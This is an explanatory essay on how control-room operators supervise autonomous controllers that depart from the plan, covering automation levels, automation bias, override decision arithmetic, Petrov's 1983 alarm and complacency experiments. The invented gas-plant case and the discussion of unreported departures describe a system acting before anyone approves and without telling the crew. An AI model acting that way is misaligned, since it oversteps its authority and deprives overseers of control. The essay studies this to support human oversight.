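# How control-room operators respond when an autonomous system contradicts the plan

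## Control rooms, plans and the moment the system departs from them

A control room is where a small crew watches and directs something too large, dangerous or spread out to run by hand, such as a power station, refinery, pipeline, block of airspace or air-defence network. The crew gets most of its information from screens and acts mostly by sending commands to valves, pumps, breakers, pilots or colleagues in the field. In many control rooms, a computer handles the moment-to-moment control and the crew supervises it.

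Normally the crew and the computer work to the same plan. Occasionally the computer recommends an action that is not in the plan, or has already taken one. The crew must then decide, often quickly and on partial information, whether to follow the plan or the computer. People sometimes go along with a system that has made a mistake or overrule one that was right.

Better automation does not remove the problem. The psychologist Bainbridge gave the classic reason in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can specify and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator therefore handles the rare, hard cases, and a disagreement between the system and the plan is very likely to be one of them.

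### Who is in the room, and what each person may decide

Nuclear power is a convenient place to start because its written descriptions of who does what are unusually explicit, although a gas plant or a refinery may have fewer people and different job titles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the crew in its safety guide SSG-76. Control room operators monitor the plant and control it by written procedure. They report anomalies and uncertainties to the shift supervisor, and they shut the reactor down by hand if the automatic shutdown fails. There are usually one or two reactor operators, and several field operators who report to them and work outside the control room, among the equipment. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an operator more narrowly, as someone licensed to manipulate a nuclear facility's controls.

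The shift supervisor manages the whole shift and authorises the crew to take equipment out of service and put it back. Outside normal working hours, the supervisor also takes on the plant manager's responsibilities, with authority to resolve any problem that might affect safe operation. A safety engineer or technical adviser oversees safety independently and gives the supervisor technical help. During a disturbance, the adviser checks whether the plant is behaving as the safety analysis predicted, but the supervisor still makes the decisions. An operations manager is responsible for the whole department but is probably off duty at night.

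When the IAEA (2018) collected comments on a draft of this guidance, one reviewer pointed out that in some countries the supervisor never takes over an operator's controls and has neither the same training nor the same rights. Technical support staff are not on shift everywhere either. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum number of licensed people per shift in 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its more recent staffing guidance, part of *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, also covers plants that rely on other available engineering expertise instead of a dedicated adviser.

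A pipeline controller watches pressures, flow rates and valve positions through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which gathers readings from remote equipment and can send commands back. The Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009) explains that some controllers move the equipment themselves from the screen, while others send people to do it. The regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), confirms in *FAQs Control Room Management* (2018) that a person who monitors the screens and tells a field technician to move a valve also counts as a controller.

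The eCFR's *Control room management* section for hazardous-liquid pipelines requires each company to define a controller's authority to make decisions and take actions. The company must also define who else may direct the controller or supersede the controller's technical actions, and what qualifications they need. These rules were plainly written with people in mind, and it is not obvious how they would apply to an autonomous system that reverses a controller's valve setting.

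### What counts as the plan

The plan is the course of action that the crew expects everyone and everything to follow. In a nuclear plant, its outermost layer is a set of operational limits and conditions, which bound how the plant may run. Within those limits, the crew follows written procedures, which the IAEA requires for all activities important to safety, and keeps to approved alignments, the valve, switch and breaker positions that a system needs to do its job. A shift instruction, such as an order to keep a certain vessel in service until morning, is narrower still and much easier to change. In air traffic control, the plan is largely a set of clearances, which specify where each aircraft may go.

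Nuclear crews in the United States also speak the plan aloud. The supervisor reads the required action from the procedure, the operator repeats it back, and the supervisor confirms that the operator has understood (Boring, 2023, *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors*). Anyone in the room can therefore hear a planned action before it happens, but they get no such warning of an action that starts in the software unless the system is designed to give one.

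A departure is an action outside the plan, whether a person or an automatic system takes it. When a reactor shuts itself down on a high-pressure signal, that is not a departure, even if no operator asked for it, because the procedures cover it and the crew has trained for it.

Rules also allow people to depart from plans. Under the eCFR, a US nuclear licensee may take reasonable action that breaks a licence condition in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action that would protect them as well is immediately apparent. For existing plants, the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* identifies a licensed senior operator as the lowest rank that may approve such action. The newer Part 53 rules extend this power to reactor operators who hold a general licence. These provisions concern licence conditions,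 which are far weightier than a shift instruction, but they show that a named person usually approves a departure before the crew makes it, whereas an autonomous system that acts first departs from the plan before anyone approves.

### Supervisory control and the three kinds of departure

In supervisory control, a machine runs the process while a person watches it, sets its goals and steps in when needed. The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does. It is low in a system that only collects and filters readings, and high in one that also infers a fault, picks a remedy and moves the valves.

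Control rooms vary widely on this scale. Boring describes the existing US reactor fleet as highly manual, with operators who alternate between watching the plant and acting on it. He expects operators of advanced reactors to mainly watch, perhaps monitoring several units at once and perhaps without a second operator. He notes that many of these changes have already happened in process industries outside nuclear power. So the crew in a nuclear study may have much more hands-on practice than operators at a highly automated chemical plant.

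When a system departs from the plan, the last part of the scale, from deciding to acting, matters most to the crew. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, reproduces a well-known ten-step ladder for this part. On the lowest step, the system offers no help. Further up, it lists options, then suggests a single one, then carries out an action if the user approves. Above that, it gives the user a limited time to veto an action before it acts. On the next step, it acts and then informs the user. On the eighth step, it informs the user only on request, on the ninth only if it decides this is necessary, and on the tenth it acts alone.

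The system can depart from the plan in three ways, each at a different level on this ladder. In a recommended departure, the system proposes something that is not in the plan and waits. In a reported departure, it has already acted and tells the crew. In an unreported departure, it has acted and the crew must find out from the process itself, for example from a drop in flow or a valve in the wrong position. The veto step falls between recommending and acting, because the system carries out its proposal unless the crew objects, so an operator who is busy with something else for thirty seconds has in effect consented.

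The kind of departure changes what the crew has to do. If the system only recommends a departure, the plan stays in force unless the crew acts. If the system has already acted and reported it, the crew must take a deliberate step to return to the plan, and that step may carry its own risks. If the system has acted without reporting it, the crew does not yet know there is a decision to make. The FAA advises that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, which would rule out the system acting on its own, whether or not it reports the action. However, the FAA standard covers aviation systems, and many industrial controllers do act on their own.

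The ladder is useful for describing a machine, but it may not predict what people do. Replying to a critique by their colleague Kaber, the human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A crew's response to a reported departure may depend as much on staffing, workload or habit as on where the designer placed the controller on the ladder.

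### An invented case: 03:10 at a gas plant

In an invented example, an autonomous controller at a gas plant reports at 03:10 that it has diverted flow away from a vessel that the shift plan keeps in service. One operator is at the screens, the shift supervisor is in the building, a field technician is outside near the process equipment, and the technical adviser and the plant manager are at home.

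This is a reported departure. If the controller had instead sent a message at 03:09 proposing the diversion and waited for a reply, it would have been a recommended departure. If it had moved the valves without sending a message, the operator might have learned of the diversion much later, from an unexplained reading. At a nuclear plant following the IAEA's guidance, taking the vessel out of service would have needed the supervisor's authorisation.

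Nobody in the room yet knows why the controller acted. It may have detected early signs of trouble in the vessel before any reading crossed an alarm limit, or it may have acted on a faulty sensor reading. The operator can let the diversion stand or override it, which means stopping, reversing or replacing the system's action. With two possible causes and two responses, there are four outcomes.

| | Operator lets the diversion stand | Operator overrides it |
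|---|---|---|
| **Controller is right** | Correct: gas stays out of a failing vessel | Error: gas goes back into a failing vessel |
| **Controller is wrong** | Error: the plant runs in an unplanned alignment because of a bad reading | Correct: the plant returns to the plan |

Operators can err by following a system that is wrong or by overruling one that is right, and a measure that reduces one error can easily increase the other. If a plant teaches its operators to be suspicious of the controller, they will probably reverse more of its mistakes but also more of its good decisions. Counting only one kind of error is therefore not enough to judge how well a crew responds.

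In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and its counterpart *disuse*, which the FAA explains as ignoring automation or turning it off. These terms describe how a person uses a tool, whereas the table describes single decisions. An operator who doesn't particularly distrust the controller and reasons soundly from the available evidence can still reverse a correct diversion.

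### Names for what goes wrong

Deference means letting the system's recommendation or action stand when the operator's own evidence or the plan contradicts it. Deference may be right or wrong, so the term doesn't imply blame, unlike the terms that follow, which describe failures.

Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. An operator shows this bias by reading "flow diverted" on the screen and never looking at the flow meter. To prevent a similar error, the IAEA's guide recommends that an operator who closes a valve remotely check that the flow has stopped, and not only that the indicator shows the valve as closed.

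A commission error is taking a wrong action because the system advised it. For example, an operator might shut down a healthy pump because a diagnostic program identified it as faulty. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. For example, an operator might miss a slow leak for a whole shift because the leak detector raised no alarm.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. For example, an operator busy with maintenance permits has become complacent if they stop looking at a tank's level because the level controller has not failed in two years. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as the permits do here.

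Sources use these terms inconsistently. The FAA traces both omission and commission errors to automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, ties automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. Because one missed alarm can have more than one cause, it is safer to use "commission" and "omission" for what happened, and "bias" and "complacency" for possible explanations.

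An authority gradient is a difference in standing between team members that makes it harder for the junior member to contradict the senior one. For example, a field technician may see that a valve is shut but say nothing when the supervisor announces over the radio that it is open.

### From noticing to intervening

The FAA divides fault handling into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation. That scheme suits a single user at a single machine. In a crew, someone may also have to speak up, because the person who sees the problem often lacks the authority to act on it. At the gas plant, someone must notice that the controller has left the plan, which is harder for anyone who has lost track of what the process is doing. Someone must then judge whether the controller or the plan is right, and tell a person with the authority to decide if they lack it themselves. If intervention is needed,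 someone must intervene while it can still make a difference.

An operator has to notice a problem, judge it correctly, speak up and intervene in time, and a failure at any of these steps can undo good work at the others. Suppose that a bad sensor has misled the controller, and that at 03:30 the diverted gas will overload the equipment now receiving it. The operator reads the message at 03:10 and correctly suspects the sensor by 03:15, but hesitates to tell the supervisor until 03:35, five minutes too late to prevent the overload.

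## When following the system is justified

Following the system can be the better choice because some systems are right far more often than the people who supervise them. Whether it is better in a given disagreement depends on how reliable the system and the operator are, and on the consequences of wrongly following the system or wrongly overriding it.

### The odds in a disagreement

Suppose there are two options, such as leaving a valve open or closing it, and exactly one is right, with each equally likely beforehand. The system picks the right option 99% of the time and the operator 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong.

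The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The system is right and the operator wrong in 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099 of all cases. The operator is right and the system wrong in 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. Given a disagreement, the chance that the system is right is therefore

0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009) ≈ 92%.

In general, if the system is right with probability s and the operator with probability h, the chance that the system is right when they disagree is s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]. The operator's dissent is informative, since it raises the chance of a system error from 1% to about 8%. But an operator who is right nine times out of ten may find it hard to believe that they are wrong in eleven out of twelve of these disagreements.

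The result is sensitive to the system's reliability. If that reliability falls to 80% in unfamiliar conditions, the chance that the system is right becomes 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The operator's judgment is then the better one to follow, even though the operator is no more reliable than before and the screen may look the same.

### Weighing the two errors

The more probable option is not always the one to choose, because the two possible errors rarely cost the same. Let p be the chance that the system is right, F the cost of following it when it is wrong, and O the cost of overriding it when it is right. Overriding is the better choice when

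(1 − p) × F > p × O,

or, rearranged, when F/O is greater than p/(1 − p). With p at 92%, the ratio has to exceed 11. With p at 31%, it only has to exceed about 0.44, so the operator should override unless a mistaken override would cost more than twice as much as mistaken deference.

Suppose the plan says to stop a compressor tonight, but the system recommends running it until morning. The operator suspects a failing bearing. If the operator is right, running the compressor until morning will wreck it and cost $2 million. If an unnecessary stop would cost $100,000 in lost production, the wreck would cost 20 times as much, and the operator should stop the compressor even though the system is probably right. If a stop would mean a week of restarting and cost $500,000, the wreck would cost only four times as much, and the operator should let the compressor run.

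The crew may also be able to idle the compressor for an hour, at a cost of $20,000, while a technician inspects the bearing. They would pay this whoever turns out to be right, but it is far less than the $167,000 (one-twelfth of $2 million) they would lose on average by continuing to run the machine. So an operator has ample evidence to idle the compressor even with too little to stop it outright. A challenge needs less evidence when a process has a cheap, reversible safe state, because a false concern does little damage. But not every process has such a state, and a shutdown can carry its own risks.

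### What an independent check is worth

The technician's inspection is an independent check if it does not rely on evidence the system or the operator has already used. Suppose such a check is 95% accurate and agrees with the operator. The system is right and the other two are wrong in 0.099 × 0.05 = 0.00495 of cases. The system is wrong and the other two are right in 0.009 × 0.95 = 0.00855 of cases. The chance that the system is right therefore falls from 92% to about 37%.

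| System right overall | Independent check | Chance the system is right, given the disagreement | Override if F/O exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 92% | 11 |
| 80% | None | 31% | 0.44 |
| 99% | Agrees with the operator | 37% | 0.58 |
| 99% | Agrees with the system | 99.5% | 209 |

The same figures can be used to estimate how much the check is worth. Suppose that mistaken deference costs $500,000 and a mistaken override costs $100,000. Without a check, the operator should follow the system and will lose an average of about $42,000 per disagreement. With a check, the operator overrides only when it agrees with them, about one time in eight, and the average loss drops below $7,000. The check is therefore worth paying up to $35,000 for, if the process allows the time.

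A check against independent data exposed a false alarm on 9 November 1979. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet attack into a computer at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and American missile crews received the warning as real. Standard procedure called for leaders to check the raw data from the early-warning satellites, and none of the satellites showed a launch. The raw data were useful because they had not come from the tape, whereas a second display fed by the same computer would have shown the same attack.

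### Wrong decisions and bad outcomes

If the system is right in 92% of disagreements, an operator who sensibly follows it will still be wrong in about one in twelve. In an accident report, each of those cases could look like blind deference. Judging by the result alone would also excuse an operator who overrode the system for no good reason and happened to be right.

A fairer standard is to call a response wrong if another available response had a better expected outcome, given the evidence the operator had or could easily have obtained in time. Whether the operator followed or overrode the system does not matter in itself. Researchers can apply this standard fairly well in an experiment, because they set the system's error rate and know the right answer on every trial. It is harder to apply after an accident, because the investigator has only one outcome and has to reconstruct what the crew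 could have known.

Many studies count only whether decisions turned out right or wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses "detrimental over-reliance" for cases where a person who was right gives way to an algorithm that was wrong, and "detrimental self-reliance" for cases where a person who was wrong overrules an algorithm that was right. Over many cases, such counts show which error a group tends to make, but they don't show that any one decision was unreasonable.

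*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) comes closer to the expected-cost standard. It compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and measures two losses separately, one from following the system too much or too little and one from failing to tell one situation from another. The distinction matters for training because occasional overrides only help if the operator can pick the right occasions. Suppose an operator has learned that the system is right in 92% of disagreements, and so follows it in 92% of them, picked at random. That operator will be right about 85% of the time, compared with 92% for following the system every time.

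Campagner and colleagues cite a more general result by Peng and colleagues, which shows that a rule combining the two judgements using only their overall accuracy generally cannot beat the better of the two. People help when they recognise what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases, where a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A field technician who knows that a sensor was knocked loose that afternoon has such a fact, and should not give much weight to the system's average record.

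### Where the assumptions fail

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in the calculation. Campagner and colleagues describe it as an idealised setting, in which neither party sees the other's output before forming a judgement. An operator's judgement is not independent if they have just read the system's message, or if their screen takes its readings from the same sensors as the controller.

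If a 99% accurate system and a 90% accurate operator make errors independently, both are wrong in 0.1% of cases. Suppose that a common sensor raises this to 0.5% without changing either's overall accuracy. The system is then right in 95% of disagreements, a larger share than before. But when the two agree, they are about five times as likely to be wrong as before, and nobody has a reason to look further. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the related point that positively correlated errors must be offset by a more accurate machine signal, a noisier human one or some mixture of the two if the machine's signal is to be sure to improve on a person's own judgement.

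A check is also weaker when it depends on the operator's own reading. If the 95% check repeats that reading half of the time, its agreement with the operator lowers the chance that the system is right from 92% to about 86%, instead of to 37%. A colleague who looks at the same screen may be this kind of check.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. It evaluated a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's answer as advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But the tiebreakers were not independent of the AI in the sense that the calculation requires. They chose the right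 answer in 71% of disagreements in which the AI was right and in only 47% of those in which it was wrong, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone.

On those figures, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, falling to about 50% when a second person agreed with the first. If the second person had been independent and of average accuracy, it would have fallen to roughly 42%. These were single judgements on fixed cases, mostly unrelated to control rooms, so the size of the gap may be different there. The judgements of a crew that shares training, procedures and displays could easily be less independent than those of strangers looking at photographs.

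A system's average reliability is a poor guide to how reliable it is in rare conditions. A system that is right 99.4% of the time in normal running and 80% of the time in disturbances, which account for 2% of its decisions, still averages 99%. An operator who relies on that average during a disturbance will put the chance that the system is right when it contradicts the plan at 92%, when it is actually 31%. Railway signallers seem to be aware of this problem. In *Understanding Is Key*, a survey about automatic train routing, the signallers all agreed that the automation performs well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it works well in disruption. These are opinions, not measured error rates, but they come from people who use the system at work.

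Finally, operators seldom know the numbers. A supplier may quote an average, but probably no one has counted how often the system is right when it departs from the plan, and few operators know their own accuracy. Small errors in these figures matter. If the operator is right 90% of the time, a system that is right 99% of the time is right in 92% of disagreements, one at 95% is right in 68%, and one at 90% is right in half. An operator alone on a night shift isn't going to do this arithmetic anyway. But operators can often tell whether the process is in a familiar state, whether the system is relying on a suspect sensor, and how hard it would be to undo a mistake, and the calculation shows why those are the things to ask about.

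### Assigning the response in advance

The override rule applies once a disagreement has arisen. Much earlier, designers decide whether a person or a machine should respond to a given failure. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for this choice based on expected value. It requires the probability that each will miss a real failure and the probability that each will raise a false alarm. It also requires the prior probability of the failure and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, which are the same for both.

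If one counts only the costs of errors, the average loss per occasion is

(chance of a failure × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (chance of no failure × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm),

and the job should go to whichever candidate has the smaller loss. Suppose that a person misses 20% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of normal occasions, while a machine misses 1% and raises false alarms on 5%. If the failure is present on one occasion in 100, the machine is the better choice once a miss costs about 21 times as much as a false alarm. If it is present on one occasion in 1,000, a miss has to cost about 210 times as much. The same machine can thus be right for a common failure and wrong for a rare one that does similar harm.

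Designers who want a system to miss very few rare hazards have to accept many false alarms, as *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* points out. The paper also cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods, in which a person with an automated aid could outperform the person alone only if the aid's false-alarm rate was fairly low.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's method can also compare different modes of automation, and they discuss criteria other than expected value. Such criteria make sense for hazardous plants, where a regulator may care more about limiting the worst outcome than about the average one. Like any design decision, though, the assignment rests on averages and can't reflect what a particular crew knows at the time.

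### Petrov's judgement in 1983

In the disagreement formula, both options were assumed to be equally likely beforehand. That assumption can lead to large errors when a system reports something very improbable. For example, a warning system might detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on 1% of quiet nights. If an attack comes on one night in 10,000, the system will produce about 100 false alarms for every true one, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being true.

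Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a real decision of this kind shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. He commanded a Soviet bunker south of Moscow that validated warnings from Oko, a new network of early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then more, up to five. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, reconstructs the night mainly from interviews with Petrov. Readings from other Oko satellites matched the warning, and the console rated it at the highest level of reliability. Poor weather ruled out visual confirmation.

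Petrov judged the warning false. He expected a real American attack to be massive, and as Forden and colleagues put it, he decided that "nobody starts a war with just five missiles." No radar or telescope had confirmed the launches. He also distrusted the reliability rating, because the system should not have been able to give the highest rating in those conditions. The satellites' agreement was weak evidence because they belonged to the same network.

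Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at "50/50", according to the Chatham House study. At even odds, whether to override the system depends entirely on which error would do more harm. Forden and colleagues say that ground radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Wrongly dismissing the alarm would therefore probably have lost them some of that time, but not all of it, whereas wrongly confirming it would have pushed a tense command towards preparing to retaliate.

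The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds, at a time of year when the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields could line up. The system's average reliability would have been a poor guide to its performance during such a rare alignment. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite in a different orbit so that at least one view of the missile fields would be free of reflections.

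Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the popular version, in which he chose not to alert his superiors. Forden and colleagues wrote that he took no action, although they thought the warnings might have gone to the General Staff automatically. According to the Chatham House study, he reported a false alarm, which fits his job of assessing warnings for others. He was also not the last barrier to a launch, since several levels of command stood above him and Soviet forces were probably not set up to launch on a warning alone.

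Stanislav Petrov was right that the 1983 missile warning was false, but that does not by itself make overriding the system a good decision. The better argument for his decision is that his main reasons, the small number of missiles and the lack of corroboration, were available to him before anyone knew the warning was false. However, most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

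## Noticing that the system has left the plan

Someone has to notice a departure from the plan before the crew can judge it. This is hardest when the system does not report what it has done, because the operator then has to rely on process readings, alarms and colleagues.

### Looking, expecting and hearing

Operators responsible for several hundred readings can't watch them all, so they look at a few at a time and return most often to those that change quickly or matter most. A departure from the plan can stay hidden until they return to the reading that shows it. If the gas plant's controller had diverted the flow without a message, an operator who checked that flow every 20 minutes would have taken 10 minutes on average to see the change.

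The operator also needs an expected value to compare the reading with. A flow of 40 cubic metres an hour looks normal to someone who has forgotten that the plan calls for 65. Ron McLeod, a retired human factors specialist who worked on refinery control rooms, published a book on supervisory control, *Transitioning to Autonomy*, in February 2026. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, he describes the same difficulty in his own car, which can drive itself. Near his home, a road with a 70 mph limit has a sharp bend where the speed drops to 40. He doesn't know whether the car will slow down for the bend, so he has to keep deciding whether to step in. Because he can't predict what the car will do, he can't tell early whether it is behaving normally. A plant operator who doesn't understand the controller has much the same problem, though in most plants they have longer to work it out.

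Alarms are of limited help because they usually compare readings with fixed limits, not with the plan. A diversion that keeps every pressure and level within limits can break the shift plan without setting off an alarm. Designers could add an alarm that compares valve positions with the approved alignment, but someone would have to update it every time the plan changed.

Colleagues help operators notice when the system has left the plan. A study of automated mines published by the Peruvian mining engineers' institute, IIMP, found that control-room operators got visual alerts but no audible ones. Such alerts work only if someone is looking at the screen. The operators also relied on talking to dispatchers, supervisors and each other, especially at shift handover. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), operators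 of new reactors will also have few physical cues and will depend entirely on how clearly their displays show the state of the plant.

### Automation surprise and mode confusion

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. Suppose a controller can hold steady either the level in a tank or the flow out of it. The operator thinks it is in level mode and types 40, meaning 40% full. If the controller is in flow mode, it sets the outflow to 40 cubic metres an hour, and the tank may slowly drain while the number on the screen looks right.

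In February 2009, a faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 indicated that the aircraft was at ground level when it was still almost 2,000 feet up. The automatic throttle switched to its landing mode and cut the engines to idle. The display showed the mode, but the aircraft was above its intended path and needed to slow down, so the pilots expected idle engines at that moment. They noticed the loss of speed too late, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam.

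Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a vessel leaks, its level controller opens the feed valve further and the level stays where it should be. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer keep the level from falling. The valve's position would have revealed the leak much earlier.

Sometimes the display is wrong. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while the control room indicator showed it closed, so checking the indicator more often would not have helped the operators. They also had no gauge for the water level over the reactor core, because the designers had assumed it would not vary. As McLeod recounts in the Knowable interview, the operators cut off the emergency water because they feared the system would flood, and this uncovered the core. He considers their actions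 logical given the information they had.

### Alarm floods

A single upset can set off dozens of alarms. When a pump stops, the flow falls, then downstream pressures and levels move out of range, followed by temperatures. Each alarm may be correct, but together they hide the one that explains the rest. Engineers commonly call it an alarm flood when more than ten alarms reach one operator within ten minutes.

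Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. It found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can diagnose a plant at that rate. If each alarm took five seconds to handle, even 50 alarms in five minutes would leave an operator only 50 seconds for anything else.

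Operators are also most likely to miss a departure from the plan during an alarm flood. If an autonomous controller responds to the upset by changing the valve alignment, its message joins the queue, where the operator may mistake it for another consequence of the stopped pump. The departure can then go unnoticed even if the controller reported it properly.

### Experiments on monitoring a reliable system

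Most shifts have no flood of alarms, and the operator's difficulty is that almost nothing happens. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that automation makes people worse at catching its failures. In two experiments, 40 participants flew a simple simulation on a personal computer, steering and managing fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges.

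*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults each completed four 30-minute sessions. Every ten-minute block included 16 faults, each of which moved the pointer on one of the four gauges off centre. Normally the software lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to spot the pointer and press a key. If the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself ten seconds after it began.

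For some participants, the software caught the same share of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For others, it alternated between the two. Participants with alternating software soon became good at catching the faults it missed, and detected more than 80% of them after the fourth block, while those with constant software kept missing most of them. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. The averages usually quoted for the published experiment are 82% with alternating software and 33% with constant software. When the researchers turned the software off for the last 20 minutes, participants who had used constant software improved but did not catch up.

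The effect disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch. They then detected failures very efficiently, whatever the software's reliability. In an earlier FAA experiment, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) likewise found no loss of detection when a computer helped people watch simulated air traffic for conflicts. Control-room operators usually have other work, so the multi-task result is probably more relevant to them.

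Still, these participants were not professionals, and the software failed far more often than any plant would accept. At 87.5% reliability, it missed a fault every five minutes. An operator whose software fails once in 1,000 working hours would see a failure about 12,000 times less often. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could matter even with software that is 99% to 100% reliable, but it did not test this. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

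### How often an operator should look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" around 2000. They argued that a missed failure doesn't prove someone was looking too rarely, because even an ideal monitor who divides attention between several things will miss some events. To show complacency, a researcher must first work out how often the person ought to have looked, which may be hardly ever if the system is highly reliable.

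A simple model shows why. Suppose that each look costs c in attention taken from other work, that faults arise at an average rate of λ an hour, and that a fault does h of harm for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the operator looks every T hours, a fault waits T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

c/T + λhT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λh).

If each check costs $1, a fault occurs every 1,000 hours, and an unnoticed fault does $8,000 of harm an hour, the best interval between checks is half an hour. If faults occur only once every 100,000 hours, the best interval is five hours. Checking that rarely is reasonable on these figures, since checking more often would take attention away from other equipment that needs it.

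The model assumes that harm grows steadily. If a fault instead becomes irreversible after one hour, an operator who checks every five hours will catch only one in five such faults in time. If that is too few, the plant needs an alarm or an automatic safeguard, because telling the operator to try harder would only take attention from other tasks.

The objection applies to the 1993 experiments. Faults were visible for at most ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught about a third of them, close to the rate usually quoted for software whose reliability stayed constant. The researchers also told participants to focus on steering and fuel, which encouraged infrequent glances, although they warned them that the software was not completely reliable.

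However, one result is hard to explain as sensible sampling. The software that caught 56.25% of faults left seven per block for the participant, while the software that caught 87.5% left two. An ideal monitor would have looked at the worse software more often and caught a larger share of the faults it missed. To the researchers' surprise, the share that participants caught did not differ significantly between the two. People may have decided early on that the software was steady and then stopped adjusting how often they looked.

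### Out of the loop

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do." McLeod says the automation in his car is similarly so reliable that his brain is not engaged in the task, so he finds it hard to pay attention and understand what is happening. Someone in this state is out of the loop. They may be awake and looking at the screen, but they don't know the current state of the process and will be slow to take over.

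If operators lose track of what the system is doing because it does the work for them, a higher degree of automation should make the problem worse. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Automation should improve results and reduce workload while it works properly, but the more it does, the worse people should cope when it fails.

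Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues examined the effects of different degrees of automation in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. According to *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, each study had to compare degrees of automation and measure performance on the automated task. It also had to measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness, meaning the person's grasp of what the system was doing. Higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance at failure and poorer awareness. The 2014 paper placed the greatest risk at the point where automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions, and a system that recommends departures from the plan is already past that point.

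An Idaho National Laboratory experiment shows the trade-off in a setting closer to a control room. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) had 16 laboratory employees run a simulated chemical plant with seven processes. At the intermediate level of automation, the software proposed actions and the participant chose. At the adaptable level, participants decided which groups of tasks to hand over. Every five minutes, either a customer changed an order or a pump fault occurred. In some faults, the pump began to deliver less with no explicit warning. The researchers measured how long the process was out of range in the minute after each event.

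| Degree of automation | Seconds out of range after a changed order | Seconds out of range after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The order reverses completely. Participants with full automation also had about twice as many safety shutdowns after a fault as those in manual control. The evidence on awareness is less clear. When the researchers froze the screen and asked which of the seven process values were out of range, participants scored lowest in manual mode. That may only mean the question was harder there, because more was going wrong.

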